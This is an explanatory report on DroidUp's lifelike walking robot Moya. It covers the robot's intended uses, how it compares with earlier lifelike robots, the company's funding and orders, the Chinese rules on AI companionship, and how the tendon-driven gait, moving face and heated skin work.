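# DroidUp's plan to sell the lifelike robot Moya for healthcare, education, customer service and companionship

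## What is Moya, and what does DroidUp plan to do with it?

Moya is a lifelike walking robot made by DroidUp, a Shanghai start-up known in Chinese as Zhuoyide. The company first showed it on 30 January 2026. According to press reports, it is 1.65 metres tall and weighs about 32 kilograms. It has a moving silicone face, cameras behind its eyes and warm skin. DroidUp wants it to work with the public and keep people company rather than do factory work. The company said sales would begin in late 2026, and the reported price is about 1.2 million yuan ($173,000).

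Moya is meant to be a humanoid, lifelike and social robot. A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a head, a torso, arms and usually legs. A lifelike robot is a humanoid with artificial skin and a moving face, made so that people will take it for a person at a glance. Manufacturers also call such machines "bionic" or "biomimetic", though these words mean only that a design imitates something living. A social robot's main job is to deal with people, and it need not look like a person. Paro, for example, is a Japanese robot used in care homes that looks like a baby seal. Silicon Chip's *Humanoid Robots, Part 1* (2025) distinguishes socially engaging robots from purely industrial ones by the AI that lets a machine take instructions or hold a conversation.

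DroidUp also describes Moya as an example of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. The software behind a telephone chatbot would become embodied if it ran in a robot that could see a visitor and turn towards them. Nearly every press account of Moya mentions the uncanny valley, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 hypothesis that a figure that is almost human causes unease. Fear of that effect may be why so many humanoid makers keep to visible plastic and metal, according to SlashGear's *'Biomimetic AI Robot' Debuts In China*.

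### The unveiling

DroidUp had just moved to Zhangjiang Robotics Valley, an industrial park in Shanghai, when it launched Moya at the opening of its new headquarters and showroom there, according to eWeek's *China Unveils World’s First ‘Biomimetic AI Robot’ Capable of Human-Like Walking* (2026). The park's managers counted about 100 robotics firms there in December 2025, including the humanoid makers AgiBot, Fourier and Kepler, according to International Services Shanghai's *Robot valley forges alliances to fuel robotics innovation* (2025).

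A user of the Sino Defence Forum, jnd85, in *Robotics and humanoid robotics & civilian drones discussion*, described a display of alternative skins that DroidUp can swap to change Moya's appearance. An anonymous forum post is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with DroidUp's launch statement, which New Atlas' *She walks, shows emotion, holds eye contact and is warm* quotes in translation. In it, a spokesperson called Moya a modular platform that the company can fit with "different gender characteristics and appearances". According to Tom's Guide's *Meet Moya, the AI that winks, smiles and walks*, DroidUp's images show a female version, which the company associates with "elegant friendliness", and it has hinted at a male one with "composed strength".

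DroidUp's other walking robots, the Walker series, were also in the showroom. (UBTech, a larger Chinese robot maker, sells unrelated machines under the same name.) Walker 2 came third in a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in April 2025. Its successor, Walker 3, is the machine under Moya's skin. Product director Tang Jun told Shanghai Media Group, the city's state broadcaster, that Walker 3 is smaller and lighter so that it fits inside a realistic torso. Tangermann's *This Robot With a Working Human Face Is Incredibly Unsettling* quotes his remarks and describes the broadcaster's footage. Moya shifts its pupils to make eye contact with the reporter, then walks stiffly past the camera as the motors in its joints click audibly.

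The other accounts from the first week add smiles and nods, but none describes Moya answering a question, which matters much more than the walk for a robot meant to handle enquiries. Later descriptions go further. eWeek's *China’s $170K ‘Social Companion’ Robot Draws Awe, Unease Worldwide* (2026), from April, credits Moya with "nuanced, extended conversations" in promotional videos, and RobotToday's *Silicon-Based Girl Evolves* describes it talking and showing emotions at a conference in Zhangjiang during 2026. Neither gives an example of an exchange, or any detail that would help readers judge whether the robot was improvising, following a script or speaking for a hidden operator.

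### The intended uses and where they come from

Articles list different future jobs for Moya. The best-attested are in public buildings, because DroidUp itself is quoted on them. TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* quotes the company on "public service scenarios" in "train stations, banks, museums, and shopping malls", where a robot would answer enquiries, give directions and provide information. The article applies the quotation to "robots like Moya", so DroidUp may have been describing its walking robots in general. Geo News (2026) lists customer service among Moya's roles, which probably refers to the same work.

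The plans for healthcare and education are reported less directly. eWeek and TechRadar both take these uses, along with unspecified commercial ones, from the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper whose video of Moya circulated widely. New Atlas, working from DroidUp's statement, reports that the company said the robot will most likely go to healthcare and education facilities, and that it hopes to see Moya used in elderly care. This is decent evidence that DroidUp has these sectors in mind, but all of it is paraphrased, and none of the accounts names a task. A hospital robot might greet visitors, remind patients to take their pills or lift them out of bed, and robots for these tasks would be very different to build and to get approved. Education could likewise mean a robot that teaches children or one that engineering students take apart.

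Sourcing is least clear for companionship. TechRadar attributes the idea of Moya as a daily companion to the *South China Morning Post*, and SlashGear lists companionship beside healthcare and business. The founder, Li Qingdu, came close to describing this role when he told Shanghai Media Group that "a robot that truly serves human life should be warm", something like a living being with which people can connect. His description leaves open who would buy Moya and where it would be used. Outlets differ on whether it is meant for the home. eWeek wrote in February that DroidUp was not presenting Moya as a household gadget, while Asia Business Daily's *165 cm, 32 kg... "Moya, It's Unsettling Because It Looks Too Human* listed the home first among the robot's intended settings.

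By April, eWeek was reporting in a later article that DroidUp was selling a "social companion robot" to relieve loneliness. The article also mentions a separate "marketing narrative" from the company about a customisable "robot girlfriend". It cites no advertisement, document or spokesperson for either claim, and it dates Moya's debut to April, more than two months after it happened. This evidence is too weak to treat the "girlfriend" label as DroidUp's own position. Similar speculation began immediately, though, with Tangermann remarking in his account of the launch that warm skin would make it harder for the company to deny an adult purpose.

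At a partner conference on 13 December 2025, seven weeks before Moya's unveiling, Li said DroidUp would concentrate from 2025 to 2027 on selling services to other businesses. His three examples were performances for cultural tourism, security patrols and "scientific research education". International Services Shanghai's report of the speech quotes nothing from him about healthcare, care of the elderly or companionship, the uses that drew the headlines in February. Li was speaking about the whole company, whose plain Walker robots suit patrols better than Moya would, and DroidUp may have kept a new product out of the speech until its launch. Still, the plan he described easily covers the public-service jobs, since museums and banks are business customers, but not sales to private people who want company at home.

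### Is Moya the first of its kind?

DroidUp has claimed a world first for Moya, but the wording varies by translation. New Atlas quotes the company describing a "highly bionic robot that deeply integrates human aesthetics and advanced humanoid movement". Tangermann quotes the same sentence with "sports" in place of "movement", probably because the Chinese word *yundong* can mean either. In the most widely repeated version, Moya is the world's first "fully biomimetic embodied intelligent robot". This claim is hard to test because "fully" has no agreed meaning and DroidUp has not defined it. It is easier to judge when split into the three features the company stresses: the moving face, the walk and the warm skin.

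Robots have had lifelike faces for about two decades. In 2006, Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, presented his first Geminoid, a copy of himself with silicone skin. It sat in a chair while a person in another room supplied its voice and steered its movements through a computer. Nadine, which dates from 2013, also stays seated but needs no operator. Nadia Magnenat Thalmann, a computer scientist then at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, had it made in her own likeness. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, she explains that when someone compliments Nadine, software turns the compliment into commands for motors that pull its skin into a smile. Its face and upper body have 27 degrees of freedom, or independent directions in which parts can move.

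Sophia, made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong, became the best-known robot of this type after its debut in 2016. It appeared in television interviews and received honorary citizenship of Saudi Arabia in 2017. Sophia usually appears without legs, although Hanson showed it taking steps on a borrowed pair in January 2018. Ameca, which the British company Engineered Arts introduced in December 2021, has perhaps the most mobile face, but it cannot walk, and its makers gave it grey skin so that nobody would mistake it for a human.

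Moya is not the first lifelike robot to walk. In 2005 the Korean university KAIST and Hanson put an expressive head of Albert Einstein, with soft artificial skin, on a walking humanoid called HUBO. In 2009 Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology presented HRP-4C, a walking robot with the face and proportions of a young woman, and sent it to a fashion show in Tokyo. HRP-4C is the closest precedent for Moya because it was nearly as tall, at 1.58 metres, and its face could move. However, both earlier robots had hard shells below the neck, and the Einstein robot's body did not look like a man's.

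Moya appears to be the first walking humanoid that a company has offered to the market with both a moving face and warm skin. Other people had already shown these features separately, in some cases twenty years earlier. Neither HUBO nor HRP-4C had heated skin or a soft body, whereas Moya has a rib cage and, under its silicone, padding that imitates fat and muscle. Fitting a machine that balances and walks inside such a body at 32 kilograms is a real engineering achievement if the published weight is right; HRP-4C weighed 43 kilograms. But the combination is little evidence that Moya is useful. A robot at an information desk hardly needs to walk, and a visitor who asks it for the right platform has no reason to touch its skin. Warmth could matter in care or companionship, where people do touch, but the sourcing for those uses is weaker.

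Others have since claimed firsts in the same small field. On 30 June 2026, UBTECH (2026) launched the U1 series as the world's first full-size "ultra-bionic" humanoids designed for mass production. *Chinese Company Unveils World’s First Full-Size Mass-Produced Ultra-Bionic Humanoid Robot* (Spooky, 2026) quotes the company's press release, which offers the U1 for companionship, reception work, care of the elderly, tourism, education and more. These uses include nearly every job on the various lists for Moya. The two claims are compatible, since UBTECH's depends on mass production and DroidUp's on the word "fully", but DroidUp had its description of a warm, sociable, lifelike helper to itself for only five months.

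### What DroidUp has not published

Although DroidUp had set a sale date for Moya, Werner, in *DroidUp Shows ‘Biomimetic’ Humanoid Robot*, found no detailed technical documentation or independent evaluation of the robot's performance. DroidUp had announced no field trials, and Moya had appeared mainly at exhibitions and in demonstration areas, where the company controls the floor, lighting and crowd. DroidUp had not disclosed how many robots it would build or named a confirmed customer. A hospital or museum comparing Moya with a cheaper machine would need to know at least how long the battery lasts, how much the hands can carry and what happens when the robot falls.

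The terms of sale are just as vague. eWeek traces both the price and the late-2026 date to the *South China Morning Post*'s video coverage. New Atlas attributes the plan to sell Moya in 2026 to DroidUp. But Werner found no official announcement of commercial availability, and Tom's Guide wrote that the company had given no details on price or availability. Months later, a reseller's listing, MVSHOP's *DroidUp · MOYA*, still marked the price as reported and not official, and gave the robot's height and weight as "not disclosed". Buyers could request a quotation, but they could not check out until the reseller had confirmed stock and a distribution agreement.

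## Who is DroidUp, and has it begun to deliver Moya?

Li Qingdu founded DroidUp in 2021, after working on walking robots for well over a decade. He is its chief executive and a professor at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology. In July 2026 he said the company had orders for more than 1,000 robots. Searches on 6 December 2026 found no report that any customer had received a Moya.

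### The 134-kilometre walk

In 2015 Li was at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, in south-west China, where his team built a four-legged robot called Xingzhe ("walker") No. 1. Between 24 and 27 October it walked 134.03 kilometres round an indoor track in 54 hours and 34 minutes. The official entry, Guinness World Records' *Farthest distance covered by a quadruped robot*, lists the walk as 1,405 laps of about 95 metres. Swatman (2015), in *Quadruped robot made in China walks over 134 km*, explains that the robot had to finish on a single charge or tank of fuel.

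It used 0.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to NDTV's *Chinese Robot Breaks Guinness World Record for Walking*, which cites the state news agency Xinhua. That is about 6 watt-hours per kilometre and an average draw of roughly 15 watts. The previous record holder, Cornell University's Ranger, had walked 65 kilometres on 0.5 kilowatt-hours, or 7.7 watt-hours per kilometre. Li's robot therefore went twice as far and used about a fifth less energy per kilometre. To compare their efficiency properly, we would also need both machines' weights, since a heavier robot takes more energy to move.

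DroidUp's publicity still relies on this walk. In *Safety and Scenario Adaptation Are Key to Unlocking Humanoid Robot Mass Production*, an interview with Li, Zhang (2025) counts it as part of the company's track record, although it took place six years before the company existed. The walk has little bearing on Moya, because a four-legged robot circling an indoor track has a much easier task than a two-legged one that must stay upright while carrying arms, a head, padding and heated skin. Li's preference for light, low-power robots connects the two, and he has kept to it in every model since.

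### Founding and first funding

The company started as Shenzhen Xingzhe Robotics, according to Zhang, and later took its present name and moved its base to Shanghai. Li had meanwhile turned to humanoids. His team built four versions of one called Xiaobei, and the website CNMRA describes the last, Xiaobei 4.0, as 1.6 metres tall and 28 kilograms, with up to six hours of battery life. DroidUp's exhibitor profile for the trade fair MWC Shanghai, *Shanghai DroidUp Co., Ltd*, advertises "over 20 years" of expertise in two-legged motion. This presumably refers to the history above, and most of those years belong to Li's academic career.

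The overlap between laboratory and company nearly prevented DroidUp's first large investment. Investors liked the team and the technology, according to Liao Yuqing, who directs the university's technology transfer office. But the university and its research teams shared ownership of some of the intellectual property, so it was unclear what a stake in the company would include. In July 2024 the university adopted new rules that let it transfer such rights, and Li's team then signed a contract for full ownership of one patent and one piece of proprietary technology. CNMRA reports the price as 20 per cent of an independent valuation, cut to 10 per cent because DroidUp has its registered office in the university's science park. The valuation is not public. DroidUp also agreed to commission further projects from the university.

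Two months after the signing, several institutions invested 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. The headline of Reeman's *Another Humanoid Robotics Company Receives $100 Million in Funding* (2024) wrongly gives the amount in dollars. Li called the investment the company's A round and credited it to the settlement of ownership. But the contract covered only two items, and Li's university group has continued to develop robots that DroidUp produces, so questions of ownership could arise again over newer work.

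### Walker 2 and Walker 3

In 2024 DroidUp released Walker 2, a modular humanoid with a tendon drive, in which motors pull on cables that cross the joints, roughly as muscles pull on tendons. Its third place in the Beijing half-marathon remains the company's best-known result. Li told Zhang that his team had wanted to finish the course without changing the battery, not to chase a ranking. He took the race as proof that a light robot can be reliable, but did not say whether the battery had lasted. Running 21 kilometres on the road is a hard test of motors, joints and cooling, but it shows little about how well a robot would do reception work.

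Walker 3 followed in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Zhang's article, it is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 38 kilograms, operates for six hours, and is over 20 per cent lighter than "industry peers" while using half the energy. The article does not name the peers, so nobody can check the comparison.

Li planned to start these machines modestly, with guiding visitors and patrolling, do "these two use cases solidly and reliably", and then move on to harder work. He said Walker 2 was already at work in several settings, but didn't name any. He intended Walker 3 for guided tours, inspections, industry and healthcare, and didn't mention companionship. He planned to spend the second half of 2025 finding out what Walker 3 could do in practice.

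### How DroidUp came to lifelike robots

DroidUp's exhibitor profile lists a humanoid platform and an "ultra-realistic facial expression robot" as separate products. Xueba 01, a robot that the company and two universities presented in the summer of 2025, combined them by putting an expressive face on a walking body. Its name is Chinese slang for a straight-A student. The robot became famous because the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted it as a doctoral candidate.

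Reports differ on who deserves credit for Xueba 01. Wang (2025) gives the clearest account in *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program*, for *China Daily*. Li's team at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology developed the robot, DroidUp produced it, and Yang Qingqing, a professor at the theatre academy, designed its appearance and styling and serves as its academic adviser. The university and the academy had worked together since 2021, when they signed a cooperation agreement and set up a joint programme in arts and robotics. Zoey Zhang, in *China’s first robot accepted into drama and film studies PhD programme*, also names the university as developer and DroidUp as its partner, and reports that the creators describe the robot as a "handsome male adult".

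Li told Xinhua that Xueba 01 is an improved Walker 2 underneath. Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) reports that it is 1.75 metres tall, weighs 32 kilograms, has more than 100 facial expressions and can perform continuously for over six hours. Its doctorate is a four-year research project. Li's group handles the technical training, and the academy works on the acting. Engineers use motion capture to record human performers' movements, expressions and gestures, then train the robot on the recordings. Yang explains a character's background and motives to the robot, and its language software turns these explanations into proposals for a performance.

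In September 2025, about four months before Moya appeared, Li told Xinhua that Xueba 01 could "sing" pieces from three kinds of Chinese opera, but that its movements "still lack smoothness and aesthetic appeal". DroidUp may have improved the movement by the time Moya appeared, though Moya's stiff walk in the early footage suggests that much work remained.

The project also explains why DroidUp, which made guide and patrol robots, began to talk about feelings. Li told Wang that a robot which learned to perform well could provide "emotional values" for people, because a human performer may be exhausted after dozens of shows and a robot will not. He added long-term companionship as another possible use. On this account, the idea of companionship grew out of the stage work rather than a study of lonely people or care homes. It may still be a good idea, but a companion robot would lack the script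 that helps a robot actor and an audience that has agreed to be entertained.

### The production plan

In the September 2025 interview, Li said DroidUp would build several hundred robots in small batches that year, and that he expected to scale up to "around 2,000–5,000 units" in 2026. Research would stay in Shanghai, while a subsidiary in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, would work on the problems of mass production.

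These targets cover DroidUp's robots in general. Moya was not yet public, and Li was answering a question about Walker 2 and Walker 3. Zhang writes in the introduction that Li stressed mass production was "already underway", but in the transcript Li says that the priority for the moment was internal development and testing in real settings, and that large-scale production would come the next year. The transcript is the better source because it gives Li's own answers.

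It is unknown whether DroidUp came near either figure. Its later announcements give order totals and describe Moya as ready for production, but they contain no count of robots built. The 2026 target was ambitious, because even its lower end required several times the previous year's output from a factory whose workers were still learning to make the product. Moya would probably be slower to build than a plain Walker, because workers have to fit silicone skin, padding and a heating system over the frame and adjust a moving face, and the company also promises different appearances. Li told Zhang in the same interview that about 150,000 yuan was a healthy price for a humanoid. That is an eighth of Moya's reported price, so he was evidently thinking of a simpler machine.

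### New money and a change of emphasis

On 4 February 2026, five days after Moya's unveiling, DroidUp announced a further investment of nearly 100 million yuan. Gasgoo's *Seeds*, a column on start-ups from a Chinese car-industry site, says two Shanghai investors led the round, the Pudong Leading Area Investment Center and Zhangjiang Sci-Tech Venture Capital. The other investors were a Henan industrial fund, Qingdao Zhenghe Industrial and a member of Xiamen Solex Technology. The lead investors and the Henan fund come from areas where DroidUp operates, as its headquarters is in Zhangjiang, a district of Pudong, and its factory is in Henan. Local funds in China often invest partly to bring industry and jobs to their area, so their money is weaker evidence of expected profit than a purely commercial investor's.

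DroidUp called this a "Pre-A+" round, although start-ups normally raise pre-A money before their Series A and Li had already announced an A round in 2024. The company may have relabelled the earlier investment. The two rounds total a little under 200 million yuan, or about $28 million.

According to Gasgoo, most of the money would go into "emotional value services" and care of the elderly. The emotional value services include companionship and what Chinese companies call IP activation, which means giving a well-known character a physical form. Of the three businesses Li had named at the partner conference in December, only cultural performances fit easily under "emotional value services". The same announcement lists Xueba 01 as a "robot doctor", which refers to its doctorate, not to medicine.

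Li defended the new direction in August on the Chinese video podcast 赛博对话 ("Cyber Dialogue"). As summarised in 赛博对话's *李清都称人形机器人工业与情感陪伴双线并行* (2026), he argued that industrial robots are hard to introduce because factories demand a return on their investment. Companion robots don't face that strict test, he said, because their value is social and intangible, so they can reach the market sooner. He expected humanoids to go into both factories and homes in the long run.

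The argument works better for private buyers than for the customers DroidUp is pursuing. A person who wants company can pay for it without calculating a return, as people do for pets, but a care home or hotel has a budget and will ask what the robot saves or earns. Li said in 2025 that humanoids needed to deliver a satisfactory return before the industry could grow out of its bubble, and he made no exception for sociable ones.

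Li is less confident in a second clip from the podcast, 赛博对话's *李清都称仿生机器人现处微表情阶段，攻克情商难题是进化方向* (2026). He says that most lifelike robots are still at the stage of refining their gaze and small facial expressions. To resemble people in spirit, they would have to coordinate limbs, face and voice, judge social distance, empathise with a situation and follow the context of a conversation. He says companion robots have a long way to go to reach this. He was speaking about the field as a whole but made no exception for Moya.

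### The version shown in June

DroidUp brought an updated Moya to an industry conference in Zhangjiang in June 2026. The fullest description is ITBear's *全球首款完全仿生机器人Moya进化登场*, published on June 18. It reports that the robot has more than 100 degrees of freedom and weighs 30 kilograms, light enough for a person to pick up. It also describes new software, DroidSoul, which combines sight, speech, touch and posture. Moya reportedly watches people as they approach, tilts its head to listen and speaks more slowly when someone hesitates.

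DroidUp had now also defined "fully biomimetic", a phrase it had left unexplained at the launch. Such a robot must have a safe, light body, express itself naturally, respond to emotion, and be able to start an interaction and understand its context. These aims are reasonable, but the definition sets no thresholds, so any maker could claim that its robot meets them.

The article should be read with caution because it reads like company publicity. It calls Moya "she" throughout, quotes no customer and ends by predicting that the robot will become a star of the industry. The weight is especially uncertain because the published figures for DroidUp's humanoids are not very consistent.

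| Robot | Height | Weight | Claimed battery life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaobei 4.0 (by 2024) | 1.6 m | 28 kg | up to 6 hours | CNMRA |
| Walker 3 (July 2025) | 1.7 m | 38 kg | 6 hours | Zhang |
| Xueba 01 (summer 2025) | 1.75 m | 32 kg | over 6 hours | Xinhua |
| Moya (January 2026) | 1.65 m | about 32 kg | not published | press reports |
| Moya (June 2026) | not given | 30 kg | not given | ITBear |

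Moya is built on Walker 3, yet on these figures the bare frame is heavier than the finished robot with its skin and padding. The discrepancy may be innocent, since DroidUp could have built a lighter frame for Moya, and Gasgoo mentions a variant of Walker 3 called X3B. Li also told Zhang that the company's 1.7-metre robot weighed "only around 30 kilograms", which contradicts the 38 in the same article. Until someone weighs a finished Moya, 30 to 32 kilograms is only the maker's figure. The weight matters because DroidUp's case for safety rests largely on a light robot doing less harm when it falls on someone.

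### Safety and the rules that apply

Li has often named safety as the main obstacle to selling humanoids. In 2025 he told Zhang that many full-sized models on the market still fell short of safety standards, though he did not specify which ones. In July 2026 he told the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, *仿生机器人订单超预期*, 2026) that a lifelike robot's silicone, clothes and accessories make it hard to get rid of heat, and that a robot that spends time among people must be physically safe and keep their information secure. Neither this interview nor ITBear's article mentions a safety certificate for Moya, which a hospital would want to see.

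New Chinese rules may also cover the robot's conversation. Yicai reports that the interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, which apply from 15 July 2026, are the first national rules anywhere specifically on AI companionship. Zhu Junchao, a lawyer consulted by Yicai, expects them to cover robots as well as apps if the software builds a lasting relationship with the user, like that of a friend, relative or lover, by remembering preferences, simulating a personality, recognising emotions and offering comfort. He sees the robot's body as only the carrier of the service, but thinks a lifelike one makes it easier for users to mistake the AI for a person.

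By that test, the rules could cover the same Moya robot in one job but not in another. A robot that directs strangers to the right museum gallery forms no relationship with them, but one that talks to the same care home residents every day and remembers what they told it might well form one.

Legal and ethical risks are one reason DroidUp is staying out of private homes for now. Li told Yicai that companionship for adults looks commercially promising but would bring considerable risk and controversy in China. ITBear reports that the company thinks robots are still two to three years from entering homes and plans to improve Moya in commercial settings first.

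### Orders and deliveries

DroidUp has changed how it describes its orders more than how many it reports. In February 2026 the company announced "more than 1,000 intended orders" across its three core markets. That total covered all its products, and an intended order does not necessarily commit the buyer to pay. In July Li told Yicai that orders in hand had passed 1,000 robots. He had just been describing Moya and its business customers, and the article gives the figure in a passage on demand for lifelike robots, so readers will naturally assume it refers to Moya alone.

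DroidUp could have won a thousand orders for Moya in five months of worldwide publicity. But the number is the same as in February, and Li may equally have been repeating the company's total in firmer language. The sums involved are a reason for caution. A thousand Moyas at the reported price would bring in 1.2 billion yuan, about six times what DroidUp raised in its two known funding rounds, and a company with contracts on that scale would normally name at least one customer. The figure is easier to believe if the orders are mostly for plain Walkers or carry large discounts. Li did not mention deposits, which would show how serious the buyers are. The same article points out that UBTech's far larger count of advance orders for its U1 robots would become sales only once customers had paid the balance.

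ITBear's June article goes further than Li, describing Moya as ready for mass production, ordered by leading customers in several industries, and already in use in several settings. The last claim would amount to deployment, meaning robots at regular work, but the article identifies no site, customer or date. "In use" could refer to just a few days at a trade fair or promotional event. The reseller MVSHOP still had no confirmed stock in August, which suggests that Moya was not in regular supply.

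The searches on 6 December found no shipment and no named buyer. Business customers do not always announce what they buy, so DroidUp could have delivered a few robots without any announcement. Still, it publicised its funding, order totals and updated model within a few months, and it would have had good reason to publicise a first delivery. DroidUp had a few weeks left to open sales by its promised date of late 2026, although a robot sold in December might not reach its buyer until well into 2027.

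## How do Moya's gait, face and skin work, and how do people react to them?

Motors move Moya's legs by pulling cables, and other motors under silicone move its face. Its skin is heated to 32–36 °C. DroidUp's best-known claim is that Moya's walk is 92 per cent human, but the company has not said how it calculated that figure. Experiments with other robots and animated figures suggest that a nearly human face often puts people off at first sight, that better movement helps, and that people would rather hug something soft and warm than something hard and cold. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on Moya.

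### Legs pulled by cables

Most humanoids have a motor and a gearbox at each joint. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* explains that a high gear ratio lets a small motor produce a large force but also makes the joint stiff, and a stiff leg takes a jolt each time it hits the ground. DroidUp addresses this with the tendon drive it already used in Walker 2. In Moya, the motors sit at the hips, according to ITBear.

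Keeping the motors close to the hip makes the legs easier to swing, because a mass resists swinging in proportion to the square of its distance from the pivot. A one-kilogram motor at the ankle, 0.8 metres from the hip, adds 0.64 kg·m² to the leg's moment of inertia. The same motor 0.1 metres from the hip adds only 0.01 kg·m². A lighter limb also hits a bystander less hard. Some cables can cross two joints, as the human hamstrings cross the hip and the knee, so that one motor moves both. ITBear mentions this kind of coupling as a way to save energy. However, cables stretch, rub and wear, and DroidUp has not said how often Moya's need replacing.

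Moya's published weight of 32 kilograms is very low for its height of 1.65 metres. LimX Dynamics, another Chinese maker, lists a humanoid of the same height at up to 55 kilograms with its battery, which would make Moya about 40 per cent lighter. If each robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, Moya would release about 280 joules in a fall and the LimX robot about 485. The lower energy would make Moya safer, but its fall could still badly hurt a frail person.

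Some details in press accounts are harder to trust. RoboHorizon's *DroidUp Unveils Moya* (2026) says the Walker 3 frame has lightweight lattice "muscle" materials that improve cooling and endurance, and other outlets have repeated this. The same article calls Walker 3's specifications secret, although DroidUp had given its height and weight six months earlier. The article also lists the older Walker 2 at 1.7 metres and 30 kilograms, which may explain Li's remark that his robot, also 1.7 metres tall, weighed about 30 kilograms.

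A walking humanoid is always starting to fall, so its control software must keep the legs under the body at every step. The software can use a model of the body to predict the next moment, choose the best movement and repeat the calculation continuously. It can also use a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. In its launch statement, as quoted by New Atlas, DroidUp mentions only a "cerebellar motor control model". The cerebellum is the part of the brain that coordinates movement, and Chinese robot makers often use the word for low-level control software, so the phrase does not show which method DroidUp chose.

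It is also unclear how well Moya navigates. Financial News' *254 Million Won... Skin as Warm as a Human* (2026) reports that it uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to plan routes and avoid obstacles in real time. Most other accounts mention only cameras. Moya has appeared on exhibition floors, which are much easier to cross than a crowded station.

### What "92 per cent human" could mean

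Reports describe the accuracy of Moya's walk differently. TechRadar refers to an "accuracy rate" for its walking style and says it is unclear how this was measured. eWeek says the walking posture is 92 per cent accurate compared with human movement. Da Costa, in *Moya Biometric Robot Has 92% Human Walking Accuracy & Body Heat*, calls the figure "a measurable leap" but doesn't give the measurement.

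The most natural reading is a comparison of joint angles. Engineers would film a person and the robot with motion-capture cameras, divide each stride into a hundred equal steps, and compare the angles of the hips, knees and ankles at every step. One simple score is

score = 1 − (average error ÷ human range of movement)

A person's knee moves through about 60 degrees in a stride. If the robot's knee is wrong by 5 degrees on average, its score is 1 − 5/60, or 92 per cent. The same 5-degree error gives about 88 per cent at the hip, which moves through roughly 40 degrees, and 83 per cent at the ankle, which moves through about 30. The company could therefore raise or lower the score by choosing which joints to include.

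A different formula, correlation, could hide stiffness, the fault that viewers notice most. Researchers often compare two movements by correlation, which measures whether they rise and fall together and ignores their size. A robot that bent its knees at the right moments but only half as far as a person would have a correlation of 100 per cent and still look very stiff.

"Accuracy" might also mean something other than likeness. Many engineers train robots to copy recorded human strides, so the figure could be how closely Moya's joints follow such a recording. It could also be the share of video frames that an image-recognition program classed as human. Under any of these definitions, 92 per cent needs a baseline, because no two people walk identically. Moya's result would be superb if two people compared in the same way usually scored 90, but poor if they scored 99. To interpret the figure,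 readers would need the formula, the joints measured, the walking speed and the people used for comparison.

People who watched the videos were less impressed than one would expect from the figure. New Atlas' reporter compared the walk to her own in high heels, TechRadar's reporter thought Moya moved like someone sore from a hard workout, and SlashGear noticed some stiffness in the stride. In the broadcast footage, Moya walks stiffly and its joints click, although Daily Galaxy's *Meet Moya* (2026) claims the robot has no mechanical whir or jerky pivot.

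Other makers are improving their robots' walks too. Many humanoids walk in a mechanical-looking crouch because a fully straight leg cannot push down any further, which leaves the controller less room to correct a stumble. Shanghai Xuhui's *会开心、会难过！徐汇企业的机器人能带着情绪走路* (2026), a local government profile of the robot maker Qingxin Yichuang, says that straight-knee walking is now the industry standard. It wrongly credits the company with inventing this gait, which Waseda University's WABIAN-2 used in the 2000s. A more original feature is software that, the company says, varies a robot's gait with its supposed mood, such as happy, tired or sad.

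### Does better movement make a robot less unsettling?

In his 1970 essay *The Uncanny Valley*, Mori predicted that a figure that looks slightly wrong would seem even stranger if it moved. He offered examples and a hand-drawn curve but had no experimental data.

In *The Thing That Should Not Be* (2012), Ayse Saygin and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched short films of a woman, a lifelike robot called Repliee Q2, and the same robot with its skin removed. The two robot versions moved identically. The woman and the bare robot produced similar patterns of response in brain areas that process other people's actions, while the lifelike robot produced a distinctive one. The researchers suggested that a human appearance leads the brain to expect human movement and that mechanical motion violates this expectation. Moya has the same mismatch between its human looks and its stiff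 walk. But the scans show only that people process the lifelike robot differently, not how much they dislike it.

Lukasz Piwek, Lawrie McKay and Frank Pollick tested Mori's prediction more directly in *Empirical Evaluation of the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis Fails to Confirm the Predicted Effect of Motion* (2014). They showed people full-body animated characters and varied the quality of their movement. They found an uncanny valley when the characters were still, but better movement made characters more acceptable throughout, and even the least acceptable one improved when it moved. This is encouraging for DroidUp because it suggests that gradual improvements to Moya's gait would make the robot more acceptable even before it could pass for a person. But the characters were on a screen, and people may react differently to a 1.65-metre machine walking towards them.

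### How the face works

Motors behind Moya's silicone skin pull or push it at particular points, as muscles do under human skin. Psychologists have catalogued these movements in people. A convincing smile, for instance, pulls the corners of the mouth and lifts the cheeks. A robot's software can store each expression as a set of motor positions and move between them. Timing matters as much as the final position. Mori described a robot for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial facial muscles. Its designer found that a smile at half speed looked creepy instead of happy.

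The only published count for Moya's head is 25 degrees of freedom, which da Costa gives without a source. His article also prices the robot at about $9,000, roughly a nineteenth of the price usually reported, so the count needs confirmation. The updated robot reportedly has more than 100 degrees of freedom in total, which is high. LimX lists 31 for its humanoid's body, and Modern Robotics & A.I. gives 56 for the current model of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Moya's face and jointed hands could account for much of the difference. The robot may also have fewer than 100 motors, because one cable can move several joints. Tesla's 2022 robot hand, for example, had 11 degrees of freedom and six motors.

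To make eye contact, Moya's software finds a face in the camera image, works out its direction and turns the eyeballs and head towards it. Each eye must also turn slightly inwards, by about 1.7 degrees if the eyes are 6 centimetres apart and the person is one metre away. An error of a few degrees would make the robot look cross-eyed, and several New Atlas readers thought Moya did. Engineers can correct a misaligned eye much more easily than a face that people find disturbing for reasons they can't name.

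When a visitor talks to the robot, one program turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program turns the reply into sound. The robot then has to match its lips to the sound and its expression to the meaning. Each step takes time, and people usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. A robot can cover a delay by nodding or looking thoughtful, if it does so at the right moment.

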